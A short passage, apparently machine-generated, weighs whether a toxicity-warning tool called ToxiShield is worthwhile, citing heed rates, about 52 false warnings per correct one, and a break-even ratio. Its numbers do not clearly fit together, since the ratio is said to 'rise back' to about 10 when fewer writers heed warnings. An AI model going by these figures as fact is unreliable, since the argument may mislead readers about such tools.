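Fewer than half of toxic writers may heed a warning from ToxiShield. At those error rates, it would give about 52 false warnings for each correct one, and most people would learn to dismiss them. If only one in 20 toxic writers still heeded the warnings, the break-even ratio would rise back to about 10.
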